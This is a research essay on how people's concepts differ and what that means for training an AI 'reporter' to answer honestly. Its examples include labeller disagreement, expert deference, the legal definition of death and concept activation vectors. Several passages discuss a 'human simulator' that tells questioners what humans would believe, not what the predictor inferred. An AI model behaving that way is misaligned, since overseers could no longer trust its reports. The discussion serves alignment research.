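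Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word.

The 50% figure can't be plain agreement, however. If a share *p* of people choose one of two answers, the probability that two random people agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

This never falls below one half, so it cannot average 33%. Even an average of 50% would mean that people split evenly on almost every question, including whether a finch is more like a robin or a whale. The 33% figure probably comes from a stricter measure, in which case comparing it directly with 88% exaggerates how much people differ.

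The stronger evidence comes from sorting the participants into groups by their answers. The statistical method infers the number of groups from the data, adding a group only when this makes answers within groups enough more alike to justify the extra complexity. Marti and colleagues set the expected noise so that two answers from one group would match 88% of the time, which is how often people repeated their own answer when asked again. Ordinary slips should therefore not produce new groups.

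The method found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. A larger sample would probably contain more, so the researchers borrowed a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. Its simplest version, for a sample of *n* people, is

estimated total = groups found + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 100 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the formula adds about four unseen groups. A refined version gave estimates of up to about 50 for some words. The paper reports that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns. The chance that two random people were in the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

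These counts depend on the method. Suppose people vary continuously in how much weight they give to an animal's size and how much to its habitat. The method would still divide them into groups, and using more questions would produce more groups. The results are good evidence that people's answers differ in stable ways, but weaker evidence that "finch" has a definite number of meanings.

### Whether different similarities mean different concepts

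Two people could agree on which animals are seals but disagree on whether a seal is more like a salmon or a chicken, because one may be thinking of where it lives and the other of warm blood. Participants answered all their questions in one sitting, so a person could also have chosen one basis for comparison and kept to it for an hour. The anglers in Wisconsin knew about habitats but rarely used that knowledge in their first sort, and something similar could be true here.

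In a second study, Marti and colleagues asked about features instead. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians. Another 1,000 people then said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two animals or two politicians, answering every question twice. Their two answers agreed 86% of the time. Using the same method as before, the researchers found 6 to 11 groups per animal and 6 to 16 per politician.

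Nearly everyone agreed on many features, though. Most participants said that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. Most said that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagree about this may disagree about what "interesting" means rather than about Trump.

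A reporter's most important questions are usually more like "Does it have feathers?" than "Is it graceful?" Labov tested where a category ends, but neither of these studies did, so we can't infer from them that people would disagree about whether there is a seal in the vault.

The participants' guesses about other people matter more for training. Participants expected roughly two thirds of people to agree with them when actual agreement was anywhere from almost 0% to about 80%, and their guesses rose only on the questions with the highest agreement. Most thought they were in the majority even when hardly anyone shared their answer. This result holds whether or not the groups correspond to different concepts, and it suggests that labellers often won't know which of their answers are unusual.

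Kabbach and Herbelot argue that speakers can communicate successfully without having the same concepts, as long as their concepts don't conflict. If so, people might never find out that their concepts differ. A labelling task can reveal a conflict because it requires Ana and Ben to answer yes or no about a vessel with a ratio of 1.4.

### Definitions in people's own words

One might hope to find such differences by asking people what they mean. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, had 125 people define nine things, including a plant, a jacket and a game. A program turned each definition into a list of numbers, placing definitions with similar meanings close together. The researchers then modelled the distance between any two people's definitions of the same thing as

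distance = average distance + contribution of person 1 + contribution of person 2 + remainder

The share of the variation that comes from the two people's contributions, called *idiosyncrasy*, ranged from 65% for "game" to 73% for "jacket".

Idiosyncrasy is high when some people's definitions are consistently far from everyone else's, so it doesn't measure whether a group contains rival concepts. Suppose half the participants had defined a game as a contest and the other half as a pastime, using identical wording within each half. Everyone's average distance from the others would be equal, so idiosyncrasy would be zero. A person can also score as unusual because of how they write, and this effect may have been larger because four in five participants were not native English speakers.

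In a more informative test from the study, participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of each thing, such as a tall oak or a potted orchid for "plant". A person's own definition predicted their choice 63.0% of the time, while another participant's definition predicted it 60.6%. Knowing how someone defined a word therefore helped very little in predicting how they would use it. Designers who want a reporter to follow Ben's concept of a bowl will probably need his judgments about actual vessels, because his definition may not be enough.

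### A boat with new planks

People sometimes disagree about a question that sounds factual. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020) gave 2,722 people in 22 countries a modern version of the ancient puzzle, translated into 17 languages. John builds a rowboat called Drifter and replaces every plank over thirty years. He keeps the old planks and then uses them to build a second boat to the same plan. Suzy says the repaired boat is Drifter, and Andy says the boat made of the old planks is.

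Of the 2,426 people who passed a comprehension question, 64% agreed with Suzy. The figure was 82% in Italy and 50% in Mongolia. In Colombia, where the participants belonged to the indigenous Nasa people, 71% agreed with Andy.

Despite these contrasts between countries, most of the disagreement was within them. Two random Italians in the study would have given different answers about 30% of the time (2 × 0.82 × 0.18), and two random Mongolians half the time. Dividing the paper's test statistic for differences between sites (113.8) by the number of people shows that only about 5% of the variation in answers lies between sites. A reporter that relied only on where a questioner lived would therefore often choose the wrong boat.

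People on both sides were confident, with an average certainty of about 79 out of 100. More reflective people were more evenly split, with 58% of those with the highest score on a test of reflective thinking siding with Suzy, compared with 76% of those with the lowest. This compares different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if one person thought for longer. But it gives no reason to expect that more time to think would bring people closer to agreement here, as it seemed to with the anglers.

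Rose and colleagues conclude that people have two criteria for being the same object, one based on form and one on material, and weigh them differently. In *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020), Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues dispute that the tests show the story to be a puzzle. According to Dranseika's summary of their objection in *Two Ships of Theseus*, the data show sharp disagreement between readers but no conflict or indecision within any one reader.

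Disagreement between confident people is more awkward for a reporter than one person feeling torn. Someone who felt torn could tell the designers that the question was ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues would not require a reporter to settle what counts as the same boat, since this is a border case, but their training procedure relies on humans to ask questions that they *think* have unambiguous answers. Suzy and Andy would both think this question has one, so their opposite labels would both go into the data. The survey may slightly overstate people's confidence, because it didn't let them answer "both" or "neither".

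### Two labellers who make no mistakes

Suppose Ana and Ben each label half of a large, random collection of vessels, with ratios spread evenly between 1 and 2. Ana's cutoff is 1.3 and Ben's is 1.5, so they disagree about the 20% of vessels in between. A reporter that doesn't know who supplied a label can give only one answer for each vessel. Within the disputed range, half the labels say "bowl" and half say "not a bowl", so either answer misses half of them:

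lowest possible error = 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

| Reporter | Ana's labels missed | Ben's labels missed | All labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 1.3 for everyone | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Uses 1.5 for everyone | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Uses 1.4 for everyone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Predicts each labeller's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ana and Ben each labelled every vessel correctly by their own meaning of "bowl". Yet a direct translator that uses a single human concept fails to match at least one label in ten, even if it has every ratio exactly right. Training will favour any reporter that can identify the labeller and imitate them.

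A reporter can learn to answer in each labeller's sense of a word even if nobody tells it the labeller's name. If Ana works in the mornings and Ben in the afternoons, the reporter can tell their labels apart by a clock in the camera's view. If it learns to use the clock, it will answer Ben in Ana's sense whenever he asks a question before noon.

Christiano and colleagues write that if training rewards a reporter for predicting human answers, any arbitrariness in those answers gives the human simulator an advantage. They discuss how to reduce labelling errors to as few as one in a billion, so that this advantage doesn't outweigh a built-in preference for honesty. For Ana and Ben, the advantage is 10% of the labels, and more careful labelling won't reduce it.

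A good reporter should be able to imitate how labellers use a word. The danger is that it will also imitate what they believe. Suppose a thief fits the cameras with a lens that makes a vessel with a ratio of 1.2 look like one with a ratio of 1.6. Ana and Ben would both call it a bowl, and so would a human simulator. A translator that knew both cutoffs would say it wasn't a bowl by either person's definition. If the training data contain no such lenses, both reporters match every label. Disagreement between labellers therefore rules out a translator with a single concept, but it doesn't help training choose between the human simulator and the translator that knows both cutoffs.

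The error rate also depends on what share of the labels each speaker supplies. If Ben supplies only a tenth, a reporter that uses Ana's cutoff for everyone gets just 2% of all labels wrong. Engineers may accept that error rate, even though the reporter still gives Ben the wrong answer for one vessel in five.

### Disagreement in real labelling projects

Real labellers seem to differ in this way, though they also make mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the items, the task and the labellers, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings, so noise alone can't explain it.

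*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the labels and explanations that individual labellers gave on the same kind of task, with four people in each of two datasets. All four chose the same label for 44% of the items in one dataset and 22% in the other. One labeller judged that one sentence neither followed from nor conflicted with the other in almost 60% of cases, while another labeller did so for 44% of the same items. Two people sometimes gave similar explanations but chose different labels, as one would expect if they understood the sentences alike but required different amounts of support before saying that one followed from the other.

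In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found a similar pattern in hate-speech labels. Three crowdworkers had marked each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and had highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, people disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. In 58% of the pairs who labeled such a post differently, both people had highlighted at least half of the words that either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This looks more like Ana and Ben's disagreement than like careless reading. But highlights overlapped about as much in pairs who chose the same label, so they are only modest evidence. Muhumuza and colleagues also acknowledge that, with three labels per post, a lone dissenter could have misread it.

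Groups of labellers can differ, just as individuals can. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), communication experts and crowdworkers rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They rated 21 qualities, such as whether the reply validated the person's feelings. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the median was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers.

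The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. A reporter could correct for this difference by shifting a cutoff, but people also disagreed about what a reply did. When one supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowdworkers, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged them to say more, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it dismissed their feelings.

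Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd judged what the supporter seemed to intend, while the experts judged the words against a formal scheme. They also mention that the crowd may have made less effort. The people seeking support had rated the replies on some of the same qualities, and for most of these the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did. This could be because the crowd and the people seeking support were both generous with high ratings. Still, designers can't assume that the crowd's labels are just a noisier version of the experts'.

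Sometimes a labeller only appears to have an unusual concept. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a labeller who named a core emotion for 184 of 1,677 items. This person might have a narrow idea of each emotion, or might leave an item blank whenever they are unsure. The paper concludes that its data can't show how much of the apparent disagreement comes from these gaps.

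### What the remedies leave unlearned

The most direct remedy is to put the labeller's name in the question, as in "Is this a bowl in Ana's sense?" A translator can then learn both cutoffs and match every label, and tracking the time no longer helps it do so. But designers have to record who supplied each label. The same paper on emotion labels notes that removing labellers' identifiers erases the differences in where individuals draw boundaries.

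Naming the labeller also requires enough labels from each person. Ana's labels for *n* random vessels show only that her cutoff lies between the highest ratio she rejected and the lowest she accepted. This gap averages about 2/*n*, so after twenty labels it is still about half as wide as the range that she and Ben dispute. The reporter has no information about the cutoff of a new user who has labelled no vessels. The human simulator can use the names too, so training still doesn't favour the translator.

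Designers can also lose the benefit of modelling labellers separately if they then combine the answers. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 labellers, then averaged the outputs to judge new posts. On disputed posts it was right 54.5% of the time, slightly less often than a model trained on majority labels (57.9%). They point out that averaging can erase minority answers that the separate outputs had learned. They also counted only one label per post as correct, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model could predict each labeller.

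Christiano and colleagues propose a more forgiving penalty. For each answer the reporter gives, the trainers generate an alternative, and they penalize the answer only if a human finds it unambiguously worse than the alternative. If the penalty requires both Ana and Ben to find the answer worse, the reporter has to answer "not a bowl" below 1.3 and "bowl" above 1.5, but between those values it can give any answer. A reporter that uses Ana's cutoff, Ben's cutoff or any cutoff between them scores perfectly, so the human simulator loses its advantage over a translator with one concept.

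This works only if the trainers consult people who disagree. For a vessel with a ratio of 1.4, Ana alone would find "not a bowl" unambiguously wrong, and Ben alone would find "bowl" unambiguously wrong. If each judges half the answers, the 10% error returns. Asking a few more people may not be enough when a usage is rare. If one person in ten shares Ben's cutoff and the rest share Ana's, a random panel of three will miss his usage 73% of the time (0.9³), and a panel of twenty will miss it 12% of the time.

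Christiano and colleagues also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human's judgment might be wrong. Such a critic could perhaps be adapted to tell Ana that some people wouldn't call this vessel a bowl. She might then decline to judge it. Christiano and colleagues consider that acceptable as long as enough confident judgments remain.

Even when the forgiving penalty works, it doesn't train the reporter how to answer Ben about the disputed vessels. That may be tolerable if these are border cases that nobody cares about, but the disputed range grows with the number of people consulted. If their cutoffs run from 1.2 to 1.7, training doesn't constrain the reporter's answers for half of the vessels.

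Dropping every disputed item has much the same effect on Ana and Ben's reporter, which then gets no labels between 1.3 and 1.5. It can also distort the rest of the data. In the hate-speech dataset, labellers disagreed on 49% of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 68% of the offensive posts but only 36% of the normal ones, so dropping disputed posts would remove offensive posts at almost twice the rate of normal ones. Dropping them from the test set would also overstate the models' accuracy, because the model trained on majority labels was right on 80% of the posts people agreed on but only 58% of the others.

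Christiano and colleagues also suggest looking for the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter, then checking them carefully or discarding them. This makes sense for slips. But if Ben supplies only 1% of the labels, the ones that conflict with Ana's cutoff make up 0.2% of the data and will look like slips. Checking them won't help, because Ben will give the same answers again. If the engineers discard them, the reporter will learn only Ana's concept.

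## When lay and expert meanings conflict

Ben's labels were correct in his own sense of "bowl", but not every unusual label can be defended that way. If someone labels a ring "gold" and a jeweller's test shows that it is only gold-plated, we would expect them to withdraw the label, not to insist on a personal concept of gold. This suggests that designers could choose among human concepts by training the reporter on experts' labels, on the grounds that laypeople already mean by a word whatever the experts mean by it.

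The argument has three premises:

1. Laypeople intend words such as "gold" and "arthritis" to apply to whatever experts say they apply to.
2. That intention fixes the word's extension when laypeople use it, even if they would classify some cases differently themselves.
3. The experts agree about the extension.

If all three premises are true, the layperson's term already has the expert's extension, and a reporter that uses that extension answers the layperson's own question. The third premise fails in some fields. Taxonomists and landscapers, for example, group trees differently. Philosophers have argued mainly about the second premise, and psychologists have tested the first.

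### Elms, water and arthritis

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech. His concept of both was the same, roughly a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm", he referred to elms and not beeches, just as a botanist would. He explained this by a *division of linguistic labour*. People who wear gold rings need the word "gold", but they don't need to recognise the metal themselves, because they can rely on others who can. He thought every language has some words that depend on specialists in this way, but that others, such as "chair", do not.

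In such cases, speakers often understand a word imperfectly but intend to use it in the same sense as the rest of their community. Philosophers call this attitude *semantic deference*, and De Brabanter and Leclercq describe it in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*.

Putnam's best-known example involves no experts. Twin Earth is just like our planet, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth could have had the same thoughts as a double on Twin Earth. Putnam held that "water" still applied only to H₂O when used on Earth and only to XYZ when used on Twin Earth. When we point to a glass and call its contents water, we mean whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass, and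 finding out what that includes may take a long scientific investigation.

On this account, the liquid's nature determines the extension, and experts are only our best guides to it. Putnam thought that if Archimedes had accepted as gold a piece of metal that modern tests would reject, he would have been wrong even about what his own Greek word applied to. This matters for a reporter because a predictor may know things that no living expert knows. Suppose it has inferred that a bar of metal differs in structure from gold in a way that no current test can detect. On Putnam's theory, the right answer to "Is this gold?" is "no". A reporter that had learned to copy metallurgists would still be a human simulator, and it would answer "yes".

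Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the idea from words to thoughts. He imagines a patient who has had arthritis in the wrists and fingers for years and comes to believe that it has spread to the thigh. The doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body, experiences and history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments like the one in the thigh. He argues that the patient there has no beliefs about arthritis, because the word means something else and the patient has had no other way to pick up the notion. Nothing inside the patient has changed, so the difference in belief must come from the community.

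If the first patient asks a reporter "Has my arthritis spread to my thigh?", the answer on Burge's view is "no", but a reporter fitted to this patient's own usage would answer "yes". A bare "no" could leave the patient thinking the thigh is healthy, so a useful reporter would add that something else is wrong with it.

Cappelen and Deutsch argue in *Reference without Deference* that neither Putnam nor Burge ever appealed to deference, and that the idea is mistaken anyway. They distinguish semantic deference, which is intending "arthritis" to refer to whatever experts use it to refer to, from epistemic deference, which is believing what experts tell you about arthritis. Epistemic deference is sensible but has no bearing on what words mean. The semantic kind is hard even to state, because it's unclear who the experts are. A leading specialist who speaks only Mandarin has no influence on an English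 word, and one who learned English late may wrongly think that "arthritis" covers muscle ailments too. If we count only the specialists who use the word correctly, something other than their usage must determine what is correct.

They also point out that people who trust a religious guru over doctors can still use "arthritis" to talk about arthritis. On their view, speakers share a word's meaning through its history in their community, and don't need any particular intention towards experts. This still makes the patient wrong about the thigh, but it removes the reason for giving experts special authority over a reporter's target concepts. Experts would have authority over a word only to the extent that the community's usage had come to follow theirs.

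### When biologists say it isn't a salmon

In *Deference in Categorisation*, Braisby (2001) tested the first premise with food. Psychology students at the Open University imagined buying an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken and reading on the packaging that it was genetically modified. It otherwise looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal. In the first study, 68 students judged in 96% of their answers that a modified item still belonged to its kind. When nearly all the genes came from a different broad class, such as animals other than fish, the figure was 47.5%.

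In the second study, 90 students also read that most biologists said the item was, or was not, a salmon (or an apple, and so on). In the third, 62 students read the same thing about shoppers. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the item as a member of the category.

| What the packaging revealed | Biologists accept it | Biologists reject it | Shoppers accept it | Shoppers reject it |
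|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified | 87.5 | 24.4 | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Half its genes from the same broad class | 85.8 | 23.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| Half its genes from outside that class | 62.9 | 27.3 | 44.3 | 31.2 |

The biologists' opinion had a large effect even where people had seemed confident. But the shoppers, who have no special knowledge of genes, had an effect too. In the first row, the biologists' verdict changed acceptance by about 63 percentage points and the shoppers' by about 23, so about 40 points can be attributed to expertise. The effect of expertise was 36 points in the second row and 23 in the third. People also followed experts less when the verdict conflicted with their own inclination. One participant was happy for biologists to say that something was a fruit, but not to say that it wasn't.

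Living things might be a special case, so Braisby (2003), in *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds*, repeated the test with vitamin C, salt, water and soap. A new process had changed each substance so much that it needed a new chemical formula. Of 60 students who read chemists' opinion, 30 followed it on every item, six ignored it throughout, and one always contradicted it. The other 23 were inconsistent, and most of them followed the chemists about half the time. Of another 60 who read shoppers' opinion, nine followed it on every item.

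These experiments can't separate the two kinds of deference. A student who reads that chemists deny a liquid is water may infer that the bottle contains something odd, which is epistemic deference, or may think that chemists decide what "water" means. Only the second response supports the first premise. The shoppers' influence suggests that some participants treated any reported opinion as a hint about the product. A reporter doesn't need such hints, because it can use what the predictor has inferred about the liquid.

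### Two senses of "water"

If people deferred fully to chemistry, they would agree with Putnam that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked 391 people about liquids, metals and animals that looked familiar but had the wrong inner structure. Of those who read about the water-like liquid, 25% said that it was not water and 21% that it was. The other 54% chose the statement that there is a sense in which it is water and a sense in which it is not truly water at all. For gold, 68% chose this two-sense statement, and for tigers, 42% did. When the liquid did not look or behave like water either, 81% said simply that it was not water.

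The longer statement may have attracted people who just thought the case was borderline. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that someone might also say a man of 5 feet 11 inches is in a sense tall and in a sense not, although "tall" has only one sense. When they had other participants rate the two halves of the statement separately, average agreement was only slightly above the middle of the scale (4.7 and 4.4 out of 7). Haukioja, in *Reports from Twin Earth*, describes results that fit a single sliding scale at least as well. Speakers gave weight to both appearance and underlying nature, and their judgments varied by degree with how similar a new sample was to familiar ones.

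Context also affected people's answers. Tobia and colleagues told some participants that a university had to provide water for a science practical, and others that a town required approval for home pools of water. People were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid water under the town's rule. In a more realistic case, both online participants and 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, were more willing to call a fast-growing, genetically altered salmon "salmon" at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. The same person may therefore want the scientific sense of a word for one question and the everyday sense for another, so a reporter's translation should depend on what the question is for as well as who is asking.

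People may also fail to follow experts because they haven't heard what the experts decided. *Conceptual Revision in Action* (Landes and Reuter, 2025) examines two scientific revisions. Astronomers no longer count Pluto as a planet, and palaeontologists now count birds as dinosaurs. In a survey of 180 people, 49% agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, but only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs, even though "technically" suggests the expert meaning.

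In their main experiment, Landes and Reuter had people spend a few minutes reading about one of the revisions, then tested them hours or days later through what looked like an unrelated survey. The readers were much more likely than people who had read nothing to exclude Pluto from the planets or to include a seagull among the dinosaurs. But when asked what came to mind about dinosaurs, readers mentioned extinction about as often as people who had not read the text. For Pluto, the longer illustrated text also reduced how often people spontaneously called it a planet.

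The seagull result suggests that many people will defer to experts once they know what the experts think. The free answers suggest that people also keep the old concept alongside the new one. If a pigeon gets into the SmartVault, a reporter that follows palaeontology will answer "yes" to "Is there a dinosaur in there?" Even an owner who has read that birds are dinosaurs may find this a poor answer.

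How far people defer to experts depends on the kind of word. Braisby describes a 1990 experiment by Barbara Malt in which people read about objects halfway between two categories. 75% of participants would ask an expert about natural things, such as a tree halfway between an oak and a maple, while 63% said you could call an artefact, such as something between a boat and a ship, whichever you want. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) reports a similar contrast. People find whales more typical of fish than sea horses are, but defer to biology when deciding which are fish. Their judgements of typicality and membership don't differ in this way for furniture.

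Hampton adds that people seldom need the strict scientific sense of a word in daily life, and use even biological and medical terms loosely without deferring to anyone. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) also concluded that ordinary usage doesn't support the theory that hidden essences fix the meanings of natural-kind terms. The case for expert concepts is therefore strongest for substances, species and diseases when the questioner cares about what the thing really is. It is weak for vessels and sports; neither Ana nor Ben, for example, would consult a ceramics expert to find out whether something is a bowl.

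### Tomatoes at the customs house

In a 2011 study that Tobia and colleagues cite, some participants said that a tomato is a vegetable in one sense but not in another. A court, however, has to choose one meaning, and its ruling records which one it chose and why.

In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that tomatoes were vegetables under tariff law, though it accepted that they are botanically fruit. An 1883 law taxed imported vegetables but not fruit, and a firm of importers had sued the customs collector to get its money back. Two experienced produce sellers testified that the words had no special meaning in their trade. The Court held that tomatoes are vegetables in common speech because people eat them with the main part of dinner and not as dessert.

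The witnesses mattered because judges give the words of a statute their ordinary meaning unless they have reason to think the legislature used them in a specialised sense. In tariff cases, importers could displace the ordinary meaning by proving that their whole trade used a word differently, but botanists could not, because the law was not addressed to them. Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter said more generally in a 1947 lecture that judges should read a law for ordinary people as ordinary people would, and a law for specialists as specialists would. On this view, the reason to use an expert meaning is that the law is addressed to experts, not that everyone already means what the experts mean.

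Under this rule, a reporter would give a botanist and a cook different answers about the fruit in a greenhouse. The rule works only if someone can find out the ordinary meaning, which may not be simple. Hampton reports that half of the people in one study agreed that a mushroom is "either a fruit or a vegetable", though only 10% thought it was a vegetable and nobody thought it was a fruit.

Judges usually look for ordinary meaning in dictionaries and, more recently, in large collections of text that show how people use a word. Kevin Tobia tested both methods in *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), with laypeople, law students and judges. Some participants said whether things such as a bicycle, a canoe or an aeroplane were vehicles. Others saw a made-up word in place of "vehicle", with either a dictionary definition or examples of its use, and judged whether it applied to the same things. Neither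 method reliably reproduced the direct judgments. People given definitions tended to include too much, while people given examples tended to focus on typical cases and include too little. People rarely call an aeroplane a "vehicle" in print because they have a more specific word for it, so a use's absence from a collection of text is poor evidence that the word doesn't apply. Designers who took a reporter's concepts from definitions or word counts would risk the same errors.

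### One patient and two death certificates

Christiano and colleagues rely on questions such as whether a person is alive to have clear answers. Lay and expert meanings of "alive" usually give the same answer, because a person whose heart and breathing have stopped soon loses all brain function, and losing all brain function soon stops the breathing and heart. But on a ventilator, a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working can have a beating heart and warm skin for as long as the machine supplies oxygen.

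In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead, and doctors in many countries now do. They call this *death by neurological criteria*, or brain death. After establishing the cause of the injury, they check that the patient is unresponsive, has no brainstem reflexes, and makes no attempt to breathe when they disconnect the ventilator.

The law does not match these tests exactly. Most American states follow a model statute, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which a person is dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. But in some patients who meet the doctors' criteria, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, still releases a hormone that regulates the body's water. The statute, read literally, would count these patients as alive. A commission tried to revise it but stopped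 work in 2023 without agreement. British doctors instead test the brainstem to establish whether the patient has permanently lost the capacity to be conscious and to breathe. A patient with some activity left outside the brainstem could therefore be dead by the British standard but alive under the wording of the American statute.

Medical staff don't all have the same concept of death either. Youngner and colleagues (1989), in *"Brain Death" and Organ Retrieval*, surveyed 195 physicians and nurses. Only 35% correctly identified the legal and medical criteria for death, and most did not apply any one concept consistently.

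For *Death and Organ Procurement*, Siminoff, Burant and Youngner (2004) described three patients to 1,351 residents of Ohio. About 86% classified the brain-dead patient as dead. But 57% also classified a patient in a coma as dead, and 34% said the same of a patient in a persistent vegetative state, though both are alive by every legal standard. Only about a third believed that a brain-dead person is legally dead. Some of these answers are surely mistakes about medicine or law, and the respondents might withdraw them after talking to a doctor, as Burge's patient did.

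Religious objectors to brain death often would not defer to a neurologist about whether a patient has died. Israel's Chief Rabbinate accepted brain-based criteria in 1986, but other leading Orthodox rabbis hold that a person with a beating heart is alive. Muslim jurists have also disagreed. A council in Amman accepted brain death in 1986, while another, which met in Mecca in 1987, allowed doctors to withdraw the ventilator but did not count the patient as dead until the heart stopped. A family may defer to one of these religious authorities instead of the neurologist, even if the two agree about everything on the scan.

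Some US states accommodate people who object to neurological criteria for death. New York requires hospitals to have a procedure for reasonably accommodating religious or moral objections, but keeps the same definition of death. A 1991 New Jersey law changes the definition. If neurological criteria would violate a patient's religious beliefs, doctors may declare death only when the heart and breathing have stopped.

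In December 2013, 13-year-old Jahi McMath bled heavily after throat surgery in Oakland, California. Her doctors declared her brain-dead, an independent specialist agreed, and the county issued a death certificate. Her family believed she was alive and moved her to New Jersey, where her body remained on a ventilator until June 2018. New Jersey then issued a second death certificate, dated more than four years after the first.

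An accurate predictor could have helped with part of this dispute. The neurologist Alan Shewmon later argued, partly from videos the family had made, that McMath had recovered some responsiveness and no longer met the criteria for brain death. Others doubted it. Whether she had recovered responsiveness is a question about her brain, and a direct translator could report what the predictor had inferred. But if it reported that no function had returned, the family and the hospital could both accept the report and still disagree about whether she was alive. Training the reporter on experts' labels would not be enough either, because the experts include doctors, legislators and clergy, who may define death differently.

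Under New Jersey's law, everyone gets the same answer, which depends on what the patient believed. A reporter that answered each questioner in their own terms would instead tell the hospital that the patient was dead and the parents that she was alive.

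## Who supplies the concepts in interpretability experiments, and who reads them

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks and translate internal states into human words. Their experiments are among the closest things to a working reporter, and in each of them somebody's judgement decides what a concept covers. One person picks the examples that define a concept, others label the data, and a different group reads the result. These people may never meet, so they may not notice when they mean different things by the same word, unlike the family and doctors who disagreed about Jahi McMath and knew that they meant different things by "dead".

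### A direction fitted to someone's examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes its task much as Christiano and colleagues later described theirs. It treats a network's state as a point in a space with one axis for each internal unit. Humans work in a different space, whose axes are an unknown set of human concepts, and an interpretation is a function from the first space to the second. The paper's method builds this function one concept at a time.

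Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network that recognises zebras relies on stripes. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations (the numbers the units produce) at one layer. The analyst then trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The *concept activation vector* is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

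The next step is to measure how much the network's zebra score for a photograph would change if its activations moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score) · (concept activation vector)

The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each activation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The concept's overall score is the share of zebra photographs for which the sensitivity is positive. Since even a meaningless set of photographs produces a vector, the analyst refits the vector, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. The analyst accepts a concept only if its scores across these refits differ reliably from one half.

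The analyst uses judgement in choosing the photographs that define a concept. Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures of arms from a search engine were enough to show that a network relied on arms to recognise dumbbells, presumably because people in its training pictures were holding them. They also fitted a vector for "CEO" to pictures from a public collection, then ranked photographs of stripes by how well they matched it, and the top three were pinstripes. The vector had apparently picked up the suits in the example pictures, and another analyst may not consider suits part of what "CEO" means.

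The repeated fitting can't detect this problem, because it varies the random photographs but keeps the analyst's examples. Two analysts with different concepts could both pass this test and get conflicting results. This could happen to the students who disagreed about sport if each used the simpler recipe for the vector in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), which subtracts the average activations of the counterexamples from the average activations of the examples.

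Imagine a network that recognises photographs of pub games and has a layer with two units, one for physical effort and one for competition under rules. An analyst who thinks of sport as exertion picks rowing and hiking, and gets the vector (1, 0). An analyst who thinks of contests picks darts and snooker, and gets (0, 1). If the network's pub-game score falls by 1 for each unit of effort and rises by 2 for each unit of competition, its gradient is (−1, 2), and the sensitivities are:

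| Examples of "sport" | Vector | Sensitivity of the pub-game score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for exertion | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Chosen for competition | (0, 1) | +2 |
| Equal numbers of both | (½, ½) | +½ |

So the first analyst reports that looking like a sport counts against being a pub game, and the second reports that it counts in favour. Both describe the network correctly. The pooled vector produces a weakly positive result that matches neither analyst's concept.

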